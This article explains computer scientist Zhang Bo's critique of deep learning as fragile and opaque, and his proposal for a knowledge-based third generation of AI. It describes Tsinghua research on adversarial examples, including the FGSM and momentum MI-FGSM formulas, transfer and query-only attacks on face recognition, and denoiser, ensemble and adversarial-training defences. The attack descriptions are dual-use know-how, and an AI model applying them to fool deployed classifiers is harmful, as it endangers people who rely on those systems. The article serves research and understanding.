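# Zhang Bo's critique of deep learning: fragile, opaque and unsafe

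## Zhang Bo and the first warnings about deep learning, to 2019

Zhang Bo (张钹, born 1935) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Since the late 2010s Zhang has criticised deep learning, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence, in which a program with many layers of simple computing units adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data. Zhang argues that such systems are unsafe because they are easy to fool and hard to explain. As a remedy, Zhang proposes a "third generation" of AI that combines data with human knowledge.

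Zhang graduated from Tsinghua's automatic control department in 1958 and joined its teaching staff the same year, according to a staff profile, IDG/McGovern Institute, Tsinghua University's *Zhang, Bo* (2019). Zhang was at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982. With Ling Zhang, Zhang developed a theory of problem solving in which a program first searches a coarse version of a problem, treating many similar situations as one, and then fills in the detail. The theory was used to plan robots' movements. In the 1990s they also published on neural networks, so Zhang had worked on them before criticizing deep learning. In June 2018 Tsinghua announced an Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Zhang as dean, according to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google’s Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018). Zhang has since become its honorary dean, the title used in Tsinghua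 University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*.

### Rules and examples

Until the 1980s most AI research used a different method, symbolic AI. Programmers wrote down human knowledge as symbols and rules, and a program used them to reason to an answer. Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020), in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"), call this first-generation AI. Their main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its makers drew rules from 700,000 games by chess masters, tuned 6,000 parameters in the function that scored each position, and used a computer that could check 200 million moves a second. A person can follow such a program's reasoning because people gave every symbol its meaning. But the method works only on orderly problems where all the relevant information is available, as in chess.

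Second-generation AI (data-driven AI) is Zhang's name for neural networks that learn from data. The simplest of them, the perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, and adds up the products. It outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold b:

y = 1 if Σ wⱼxⱼ > b, and y = 0 otherwise.

A modern image classifier stacks many layers of similar units and has millions of weights. Nobody gives it a rule for what counts as a dog. Instead, people label a large collection of pictures, and the network receives each picture as a list of pixel values and computes a score for every possible label. A loss function turns the gap between those scores and the correct label into a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to that number, and another, gradient descent, shifts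 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Many rounds of this bring the network close to

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)].

Here f_θ is the function the network computes with weights θ, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over pairs of a picture x and its label y. Training searches for the function with the smallest average loss.

Zhang and colleagues name three conditions under which f* approaches the true relation between pictures and labels. The choice of network and loss function must not depend on the data, the number of examples must grow without limit, and the examples must be complete and free of noise. Real measurements never meet the last condition, and the 2020 paper partly attributes deep learning's fragility to this.

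The method still worked very well in practice. On ImageNet, a library of 14 million labelled pictures, Zhang and colleagues put the error rate of machines at 50% in 2011 and 3.57% in 2015, when a Microsoft network did better than people, who err on 5.1%. The real fall was probably less steep, because the 3.57% comes from a contest that accepted an answer if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, and the 50% may come from a stricter count. Speech recognition in quiet conditions went from about 80% correct in 2001 to more than 95% in 2017. Before 2015 no Go program had played above the level of a strong amateur, but in March 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Zhang and colleagues find it most surprising that none of this took expert knowledge of the subject. The networks worked from raw pixels, sound waves and the layout of the stones on the board.

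### How a small change fools a network

Zhang's case relies most on a weakness that researchers elsewhere discovered. Ling, Ji and Ren's *面向深度学习系统的对抗样本攻击与防御* (2018), a Zhejiang University survey of attacks on deep learning and defences against them, credits the discovery to Christian Szegedy and colleagues. In 2013 Szegedy's group found that slight changes to a picture could make a network return whatever wrong label the attacker wanted. An input that someone has altered in this way, often too slightly for a person to notice, is called an adversarial example.

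Making an adversarial example is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. The attacker computes how the loss depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, does this in a single step. Later attacks take many small steps and recalculate the direction after each.

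In 2018 researchers did not agree on why such small changes are enough. Ling and colleagues list several hypotheses, among them that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, that training does too little to smooth them, and that pictures contain very many numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite of the first, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a plain weighted sum. The perceptron formula shows how that would work. Suppose the attacker adds a small amount ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. The sum then rises by ε Σ|wⱼ|. With 150,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, the rise is 15, although no input has changed by more than 0.01. That can carry the sum over a threshold that the original picture missed by a wide margin.

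Adversarial attacks also work on physical objects. Ling and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alexey Kurakin's team printed adversarial pictures and photographed them with a phone. Most of the photographs still fooled the classifier. Another team printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. A third put stickers on a stop sign, which a classifier then misclassified as a speed limit sign.

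Robustness is a model's ability to stay correct when its input is disturbed or differs from its training data. High accuracy doesn't guarantee it. An error rate of 3.57% is an average over ordinary photographs. An attacker looks for the worst case, so a network with a low average error rate can still fail on nearly every picture the attacker alters.

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave a particular output. When a rule-based program goes wrong, an engineer can look for the faulty rule, but in the late 2010s nobody could work out a neural network's reasons by inspecting its millions of weights. This lack of explainability makes poor robustness harder to manage, because engineers who don't know why a network is right have little basis for predicting where it will be wrong, and they can't test every possible input.

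### The statements of 2017 to 2019

In 2017, the year after AlphaGo's victory, Zhang published an article titled 后深度学习时代的人工智能 ("Artificial intelligence in the post-deep-learning era"). The prefix 后, "post-", implied that deep learning was a stage the field would pass through. Jiao Licheng, a vice-president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, also used the prefix in the title of a talk that August. In *人工智能时代后深度学习的挑战与思考*, Jiao (2017) listed the bottlenecks as weak theory, too little variety in model structure, heavy use of resources and dependence on data. The list doesn't include deception or opacity, and much of what Jiao asked for was better deep learning, with models that use fewer resources and learn from few examples. By March 2019 the phrase was in the title of a Chinese journal article, *Artificial intelligence is entering the post deep-learning era* (2019).

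The American psychologist Gary Marcus came closer to Zhang's position at the end of 2017. His *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* raised ten concerns and concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" if the field is to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. The view that learning from data is not enough by itself therefore had a prominent advocate outside China before Tsinghua's institute existed.

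That institute gave Zhang a place to pursue the alternative. Its declared focus was fundamental theory, and *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* (Boynton, 2018) also gave basic theory as its first line of work. The institute grew quickly, opening an eighth research centre by July 2019, according to *张钹*, an index of reports on Zhang by the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

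Zhang's plainest statement of the period came on 13 May 2019, at the opening of the institute's Center for Fundamental Theories. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reported that Zhang saw explainability and robustness as the weakness of second-generation AI. Zhang said the next generation would have to be comprehensible and more robust if AI was to serve in security-sensitive or safety-critical settings. Xinhua's reporter added self-driving cars, surgical assistants and power grids as examples of such settings, and described a photo of a sloth that a system mistakes for a racing car after an unnoticeable change.

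The remark about safety is conditional on how deep learning is used. A music recommender can be fragile and opaque without endangering anyone. The same kind of model is dangerous when it controls a car, because a rare error may kill and nobody can say in advance which inputs will cause it. As Xinhua reported it, the speech gave no figure for how often such errors happen outside the laboratory. The experimental support came from attacks like those in the Zhejiang survey, and Zhang's own group had been adding to these attacks since 2017.

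Zhang also told the audience that Tsinghua researchers had been discussing the future of AI since 2014. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues write that people were finding flaws in deep learning as early as 2014, and that these flaws were signs of a bottleneck ahead. Both statements were made several years later, so they show how Zhang came to interpret the discovery of adversarial examples, but not that Zhang interpreted it that way at the time.

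In September 2019 Zhang spoke at CCAI, a Chinese AI congress. Leiphone headed its report with the remark that the charm of artificial intelligence is that it is always on the road, which suggests that Zhang did not think the field had reached a dead end.

A blunter claim, that deep learning has hit the ceiling, is also attributed to Zhang. The wording comes from the Shanghai outlet Kankanews, in its summary at the head of an interview with Zhang by its reporter Zhou, from the time of the 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. In the interview, Zhang called for more original research and said that existing AI techniques face bottlenecks or touch a ceiling. Zhang described deep learning itself as very unsafe, easy to deceive, easy to attack and hard to extend to new fields. A system that has learned to recognise animals, Zhang said, has to start again from the beginning with other objects.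 Zhang also credited deep learning with turning pattern recognition into a general tool that people could use without expert knowledge of the field. In its summary, the outlet also said that AI would struggle to develop beyond speech recognition, image recognition and Go. If that was Zhang's forecast, the language models of the next few years proved it wrong.

Zhang may have been more or less a lone dissenter in a boom in 2017, but he wasn't by 2019. Xiang (2019), in *Chinese AI companies brace for winter as technology and market face bottleneck*, described "bottleneck" as the industry's new buzzword and quoted Yuan Peijiang, the founder of the Chinese start-up SensingTech, as saying that current technology had reached one. The criticism didn't damage Zhang's standing in China either. Leiphone reported that he became the second scientist to receive the Wu Wenjun award for highest achievement,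 a Chinese prize for work in AI.

Zhang's main addition was to treat the attacks, together with the opacity, as evidence that learning from data alone had limits as a method. Ling and colleagues had considered the same attacks in 2018 but treated them as a security problem, and wanted better ways to assess and defend deep learning systems from data collection to daily use. Marcus had also found limits in the method, but he set them against the goal of general intelligence. In his speech of May 2019, Zhang tied the limits to whether people could trust a system in a dangerous job.

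The record of defences up to 2018 gave this diagnosis some support. Ling and colleagues report that researchers at MIT and Berkeley examined eight defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that improved attacks could break seven. The defences may well have failed because of a fault in the design, but the reason may also be that the field had been working on them for only about five years. Even if the design is at fault, the missing part may not be human knowledge. Zhang needed a separate argument to show that it was, and had not yet set it out in full in 2019.

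## How the Tsinghua group fooled image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The 2020 paper's evidence that deep learning is fragile comes from a Tsinghua group around Zhu Jun, one of the paper's three authors. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as their own team's work, but Zhang is not an author of the attack, the neuron study or the two defences described below. Zhu's doctoral student Dong Yinpeng was the central figure in the attacks. Zhang later sat on the committee that examined Dong's thesis.

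### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that small changes to many pixels add up in a weighted sum, also accounts for large swings in a classifier's confidence. A simple classifier might take pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and give each pixel a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. It uses the weighted sum as a score, s, and converts the score to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a picture scores −1 for the label "dog", the classifier gives it a 27% probability of being a dog and rejects the label.

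An attacker now shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but 10,000 of them raise the score by 3, from −1 to +2, which raises the probability of "dog" from 27% to 88%.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel became brighter or darker, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves.

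In a deep network the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, plays the part of the weights. As a formula, the single step of the fast gradient sign method is

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, J the loss and ε the most any pixel may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's effect on the loss, so every pixel changes by the full ε.

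### An attack with momentum

The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, and the owner of a working system rarely publishes them. The attack is still practical because adversarial examples made against one model tend to fool other models too, a property called transferability. An attacker can therefore make an example using a public network and use it against one whose weights are secret.

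With the attack methods known in 2017, there was a tradeoff between fooling the network under attack and fooling other networks. A single-step attack transfers fairly well to other networks but often fails even on the one under attack, because that network stops behaving like a weighted sum once the changes get larger. Taking T smaller steps of size α = ε/T, and recalculating the gradient at each one, almost always fools the attacked network but transfers worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) explain the worse transfer as overfitting to quirks of the attacked network that other networks don't share.

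Their remedy, MI-FGSM, borrows momentum from the training of neural networks. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total g:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack starts with the original picture and a running total of gradients, g₀, set to 0. At each step it computes the gradient and divides it by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients vary widely in size from step to step. It multiplies the running total by a decay factor μ and adds the scaled gradient. Then it moves every pixel by α in the direction of the new total. With μ = 0 this is the ordinary many-step attack. Dong and colleagues found that transfer worked best with μ at about 1, where all past gradients count equally.

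Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel over three steps are +3, −1 and +2. Without momentum, the pixel's value goes up, down and up, and ends one step above where it began. With momentum, at μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the value goes up all three times.

The group tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all the networks in the study had classified correctly. No pixel could change by more than 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each network got wrong when the attacker had used only Inception v3, a Google image classifier, to alter them.

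| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Momentum more than doubled the success of the ten-step attack on the three unseen networks without reducing it on the attacked one. Dong and colleagues argue that different networks have similar boundaries between labels, but that each also has small pockets around a picture where it alone goes wrong. An attack that always follows the latest gradient easily gets stuck in such a pocket, and the running total carries it past. As evidence, they found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks, likewise describes the running total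 as a way to prevent strong swings back and forth.

The paper also mentions a simpler explanation. When a pixel's value goes up and then down, the changes partly cancel and the pixel doesn't use its full allowance. Momentum tends to keep each pixel changing in the same direction, so it produces more noise overall under the same per-pixel limit, which may account for some of the gain in transfer.

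The group raised the success rate further by attacking several networks at once. It averaged their logits, the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the average. Pictures made against three of the four networks fooled the fourth 70% to 88% of the time. Dong and colleagues compare this to training on more data, because a picture that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new one. In 2017 the research group Google Brain ran an attack and defence contest at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Tsinghua group used this method to win both attack events, one for causing any error and the other for causing a chosen error.

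Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a photograph of the Alps. Inception v3 classified the original correctly with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of MI-FGSM the picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a dog with 99.99% confidence. Its confidence was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one, so it gave no warning of the error. This example is the easiest case for an attacker because the attacker had full access to Inception v3. The success rates on unseen networks are a better measure of the danger to a system whose owner keeps the weights secret.

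An attacker can also query the real system instead of using a substitute network. Dong's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (2021), describes a method for attacking face recognition systems that needs only the system's final decision on each picture. The method worked against a commercial system. Such attacks usually take many queries, which can cost money or expose the attacker.

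### The neuron for birds' heads

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) used altered pictures to study what happens inside networks when attacks fool them. Earlier researchers had reported that single units, or neurons, in image networks come to detect objects and their parts without being explicitly trained to. The Tsinghua group asked whether these detectors still worked under attack.

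It altered each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set in ten ways, each time aiming for a label to which the networks gave a very low probability. For every neuron, it then compared the 1% of genuine pictures with the 1% of altered pictures that produced the strongest response. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the genuine pictures that most excited neuron 147 of the layer pool5 showed birds' heads. The altered pictures that most excited it showed many different things, including people, beer bottles and horses, and the attack had caused the network to label most of these pictures as birds. Altered pictures of birds, which the network now labelled as something else, did not excite the neuron.

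Dong and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to patches that go with the output "bird", whatever the picture shows, rather than truly detecting birds' heads. They found the same pattern when they compared whole pictures in feature space, where a neural network represents each input as a vector of numbers. In VGG-16, an altered picture was on average 26% further from genuine pictures of its own class than those pictures were from one another. It was 27% closer to the class the attacker had chosen than the two classes normally are to each other.

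The 2020 paper gives a slightly different explanation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the people, bottles and horses excited the neuron because they contained fragments similar to a bird's head, and the network therefore took them for birds. The attacker had computed the changes to these pictures specifically to make networks misclassify them, although this explanation makes it sound as if the network might confuse an ordinary bottle with a bird. The layer pool5 comes shortly before the final decision, so it is not very surprising that a change that makes the network answer "bird" also excites a neuron associated with birds. The study is good evidence that the neuron stops reliably indicating birds under attack, but weaker evidence that it does not indicate them in ordinary photographs.

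Inside the network, a bottle altered to pass as a bird still differed measurably from a real bird. The group used such differences to detect altered pictures. Their test flags a picture whose position in feature space is unusual for the label the network gave it. For ResNet-18, another network in the study, the test scored 0.926, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) measured the breakdown in a shorter version of the study, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They counted the neurons in VGG-16 that corresponded to objects people had marked in a set of pictures. The share was 34.6% for genuine pictures and 6.4% for altered ones.

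### Two defences

The group also tried to stop the attacks. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to clean a picture before the classifier receives it. They first did this in the usual way, by training the network to make the cleaned picture match the original pixel by pixel. It removed well over half of the noise but didn't help against attacks that used the defended classifier. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer of the classifier, and by the top layer it was almost as disruptive as before.

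The group therefore changed what the denoiser learned to match. Its new loss was

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖,

where x is the original picture, x̂ the cleaned one, and f(·) the activity in one of the classifier's last layers. The denoiser no longer had to restore the pixels. It only had to make the classifier respond as it would to the original. The cleaned pictures in fact contained more pixel noise than the altered ones, because the denoiser added helpful noise of its own as well as removing some of the attacker's.

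The next table gives the percentage of pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly, again with a limit of 16 brightness levels. Ensemble adversarial training, the best earlier defence for large pictures, trains the classifier on altered pictures made with several networks.

| Defence | Genuine pictures | Attack made with the defended classifier | Attack made with another network |
|---|---|---|---|
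| None | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Guided denoiser | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

Training the guided denoiser took only 30,000 original images, compared with 1.2 million for ensemble adversarial training. It also protected a classifier it was not trained for almost as well as a denoiser made for that classifier. A version of it won the defence event at the 2017 NIPS contest, ahead of entries from 106 other teams, scoring 0.953 to the runner-up's 0.924.

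These results depend on what the attacker knew. Liao and colleagues call the attacks in the third column "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge, but they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word, because the attacker knew the classifier but did not take the denoiser into account. The contest had a similar limit, since the organisers ran the same altered pictures through every team's defence. Dong's thesis lists denoising among the defences that transform the input, and Dong writes there that attacks designed for such defences break them easily. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits the guided denoiser with robustness to white-box attacks.

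The second defence combined the votes of several networks. Voting helps little if an example that fools one network also fools the others, and networks that learn separately from the same pictures tend to make similar mistakes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the networks together so that they would agree on the right label and disagree on the wrong ones. Suppose three networks each give a picture of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog. One should spread the other 30% over car, frog and ship, another over plane, truck and cat, and the third over the labels that are left. If an attacker alters the picture to get the answer "cat", only one network already gives that label a share of its 30%.

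To measure the disagreement, Pang and colleagues take each network's probabilities for the wrong labels as a vector and scale it to length 1. They place the vectors side by side in a matrix M and compute

ED = det(MᵀM).

This is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is 0 when two networks divide probability among the wrong labels in the same proportions, and 1 when all the vectors are at right angles, as in the dog example. Training rewards correct answers and a high log(ED). It also needs to reward leaving some probability on the wrong labels, because a network that gives "dog" a probability of 100% has none left to divide among them.

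The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and this time the attacker had full knowledge of all three networks. When each pixel could change by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary ensemble classified 6.6% of the altered pictures correctly and the new one 30.4%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose very slightly, and training took only about 10% longer. With 100 classes and half the permitted change, the gain was much smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3%. The defence still failed on most altered pictures, and a better attack than the ten-step one used in the test could only lower the 30.4%. Pang and colleagues write that no existing defence, including theirs, prevents errors once the changes become larger.

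Zhang and colleagues report that both defences succeeded, but concede that most current defences rely on trial and error and that later attacks soon break many of them. They attribute this partly to deep learning's lack of understanding, and so argue for adding knowledge.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences, and it adds no human knowledge. Instead of the smallest average loss, it looks for the weights θ with the smallest average worst-case loss:

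min over θ of E[ max over x* near x of ℓ(f_θ(x*), y) ].

The inner part is an attack that searches slightly altered versions x* of each training picture x for one with a high loss. The outer part is normal training, which adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct label y to that version too.

Dong and colleagues tried this in the neuron study, with an extra term that kept a picture and its altered version close together in feature space. VGG-16's accuracy on the altered ImageNet pictures rose from 0.3% to 45.7%, while its accuracy on genuine pictures fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. But the group had made those altered pictures with the original networks, before the new training. In a separate test with the one-step attack, which could change each pixel by 5 brightness levels out of 255, the retrained network got only 10.2% right, up from 2.0% for the original.

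The new training also made the neurons easier to interpret. In the 2017 study, they responded more often to what an altered picture really showed. In the 2019 version, the share of neurons that matched objects in altered pictures rose from 6.4% to 17.4% in VGG-16, but only from 6.1% to 6.8% in ResNet-18. For VGG-16, at least, a change in training alone improved both robustness and explainability, which Zhang finds missing in second-generation AI. This weakens the argument that AI needs human knowledge because networks are fragile, although the improved network was still far from reliable.

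Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. With a ten-step attack, the program must compute ten extra gradients for every altered picture before it can adjust the weights once. Liao and colleagues noted in 2017 that, for this reason, adversarial training on ImageNet in practice used only the one-step attack. The training also protected networks only partially. When Dong, Liao and colleagues ran their momentum attack on six networks together, the altered pictures fooled a seventh, trained with ensemble adversarial training, between 23% and 40% of the time.

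By the end of 2021 the Tsinghua group had compared 16 defended models under 15 attacks. Dong concludes from this that adversarial training is the most effective way to make a network robust, and that its benefits carry over to other kinds of attack. They carry over only in part, since Dong also writes in the thesis that a network trained on a single attack method cannot effectively resist unknown ones. To address this, the group trained networks on a range of altered versions of each picture instead of one, and reported better robustness than with ordinary adversarial training. The 2025 survey still lists variants of adversarial training among the popular defences.

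Defining a small change remains difficult. Most researchers, including Dong, set a mathematical limit on how much the altered picture can differ from the original, often a maximum change for each pixel. Dong acknowledges that many real threats fall outside such limits. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, so a network can be robust to every change within the limit and still misread the sign.

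## The 2020 case for a third generation of AI

In September 2020 Zhang and colleagues published the argument, missing until then, that deep learning lacks human knowledge. Its steps are numbered below.

1. Deep learning is sure to find the true relation between inputs and labels only if the choice of network and loss function doesn't depend on the data, the examples are vast in number, and the data are complete and free of noise.
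2. Real measurements are always incomplete and noisy, so this guarantee fails.
3. Deep networks pick up local patches that recur in pictures. They rarely find meaningful parts, such as a dog's head or legs.
4. For both reasons networks generalise badly, which makes them easy to fool. Because of step 3, people also can't follow their decisions.
5. Human reasoning uses meaningful concepts and background knowledge, and is both robust and explainable.
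6. Symbolic AI has such concepts, but it copes only with orderly problems, and its symbols mean nothing to the machine.
7. Safe and trustworthy AI must therefore combine the two approaches and draw on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together.

The English version, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2023), *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, has the same thesis. Its reference list adds seven works on attacks and defences, two of which complicate the argument. One, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, is the standard paper on adversarial training, a defence that uses no human knowledge. In the other, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, including the Tsinghua group's ensemble. The newest work on the list dates from 2021, and none of the listed works deals with large language models.

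### What the guarantee covers

Losing a guarantee is not the same as failing. People also learn from incomplete and noisy experience, and step 5 counts them as robust.

There is also a gap between steps 2 and 4, because the guarantee concerns only the average error over pictures that occur in the world. If one picture in a billion carries a carefully computed alteration, a network that gets every such picture wrong loses only a billionth of its accuracy. It could therefore come arbitrarily close to the true relation on average and still be easy to fool. Perfect data would not necessarily cure adversarial examples, so the argument depends mainly on step 3.

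Other researchers started from similar premises but chose different remedies. In a 2020 keynote for SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, the mathematician Xu Zongben gave a closely related list of assumptions. Xu used "large capacity" to mean the range of functions a network can represent, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the number of examples. Learning needs both, because a network that is too simple will miss the true relation however much data it is trained on. Xu proposed fitting the loss function to the noise in the data, deriving the network's structure from a model of the problem, and teaching from easy examples to hard ones. Some of these methods use knowledge, but none requires a machine that reasons with symbols.

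### Raising features to symbols

For step 3, Zhang and colleagues rely on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A program can manipulate the symbol "dog" correctly without linking it to actual dogs, because the meaning exists only for the programmer. Zhang and colleagues argue that deep learning fails to supply this link, even though it starts from pictures and sounds, because its patches can't be put together into objects. They describe the result as sensation without perception. As evidence they cite the bird neuron in VGG-16, which supports their argument only for networks under attack.

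Their first remedy, the dual-space model, imitates the brain. Perception takes place in feature space, and reasoning in semantic space, which holds the meaningful concepts and parts that people use. The machine uses knowledge to turn features into symbols. For example, it identifies a leg, a head and a tail from patches of fur, and then a dog from those parts. Small changes to the picture should then matter less, because the machine could check the parts against one another. But if neural networks also detect the parts, an attacker can try to fool those networks instead.

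In 2020 only pieces of this model existed. The example for knowledge and reasoning was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equal to 200 million printed pages, collected about 100 candidate answers to a question, and scored them against further evidence with up to 100 methods of reasoning. It worked on text, so it did not link symbols to what a machine sees.

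For perception, the Tsinghua researchers had built Triple-GAN, a system of three networks. One generates pictures for a given label, a second, the classifier, predicts labels for real pictures, and a third is trained to distinguish these pairs from genuine ones. The generated pictures improved the classifier when labels were scarce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system had learned the inner meaning of objects. This conclusion is generous, because a network can generate a convincing picture of a dog without having a separate concept of a leg.

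Another Tsinghua network had six layers and a penalty that limited how many units could be active at once. After training on pictures with plain backgrounds, some of its output units responded to whole faces, cars, elephants or birds. Zhang and colleagues concede that this captured only part of the meaning, because the network could not separate wholes, parts and smaller parts.

They add that a machine can't learn concepts such as eating or sleeping from pictures alone and would have to act in the world. They propose using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They describe research on it as being at a relatively early stage, and note that its performance often drops sharply when information is incomplete or data are scarce.

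### Turning knowledge into vectors

The single-space model works in the opposite direction. It keeps everything in vectors, where computers are fast, and turns knowledge into vectors too. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. The probability of finding the word c near the word w is

p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w),

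where v_c and v_w are the two words' vectors and the sum runs over every possible neighbour c′. Suppose "dog" has only two possible neighbours, "bark" with a product of 2 and "tax" with a product of 0. The formula gives "bark" a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Training adjusts the vectors until such probabilities match real text, and words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues call the result a quasi-semantic space, because the vectors carry information about meaning. They also note that a word loses much of its meaning when it becomes a vector.

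Knowledge can also enter as a starting assumption. In Bayesian learning, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is

p(h | d) = α · p(d | h) · p(h),

where p(h) is its probability beforehand and α makes the total 1. Suppose two networks fit a set of animal photographs equally well, but one relies on the animal's shape and the other on the grass behind it. The data can't decide between them. If prior knowledge gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, those figures stand, and predictions follow the shape. The group had developed a way to feed logical rules into such learning and had released a software library, ZhuSuan, for combining it with deep networks. An exact calculation over all possible networks takes too long, so these methods approximate it.

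The group tested the single-space model most directly by having it answer textbook questions from a picture and a passage of text. One question was how many types of layer lie below the continental crust, with 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues report that performance on such multiple-choice questions was only slightly better than random guessing.

The three-space model combines the two plans. It converts features into symbols through the quasi-semantic space, and converts symbols back into vectors. Zhang and colleagues present it as a diagram and a strategy, without a working system or experiment. They pursue both routes because neither is certain. Too little is known about the brain to be sure whether a machine's concepts would match a person's or whether a machine could be conscious. They also could not say how much deep learning would improve with better algorithms.

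The single-space route has since advanced much further. The translation formula in the 2020 paper gives the probability of each word based on the source sentence and the words already translated. Large language models, which became the main test of Zhang's critique after 2021, make almost the same calculation when they predict each piece of text from what came before.

### Explaining a network or building a clear one

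The 2020 paper says networks are hard to explain because of the gap between feature space and semantic space, an idea it credits to Zhang's 2017 article. Researchers can try to explain a finished network or train one that is understandable from the start.

In a Tsinghua example of explaining a finished network, Wang Yulong, Su Hang and Hu Xiaolin searched for the part of an image network that matters most to a decision. They attached an adjustable gate to each output channel in each layer, left the network's own weights alone, and minimised

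L = KL(p ‖ q) + Ω.

Here p is the full network's probabilities for the possible labels, q is the probabilities with the gates in place, and KL measures how much the two differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. The term Ω rewards closing gates. The channels whose gates stay open form a small subnetwork that gives nearly the same answer. In higher layers, the pattern of open gates differed clearly between classes. The open gates show which channels matter but not what they represent, and Zhang and colleagues concede that such explanations may not match how the network really works.

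To build an understandable network, Dong Yinpeng and colleagues trained one on pictures or video together with text. They extracted topics from the text and added a second term to the loss:

L = −log p(y | x, h) + λ · L_I(φ(x), s).

The first term penalises wrong answers y for the input x, given the context h. The second is large when the network's features φ(x) don't correspond to the topics s, and λ sets the second term's weight. A person can then trace an answer back to features with known meanings. The method adds human knowledge, as step 7 requires, but it makes only the chosen topics readable.

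### How black is the box now?

Researchers have since learned to interpret much of what happens inside networks, mostly in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, its answer changed to Sacramento. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks learn only fragments that can't be combined. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

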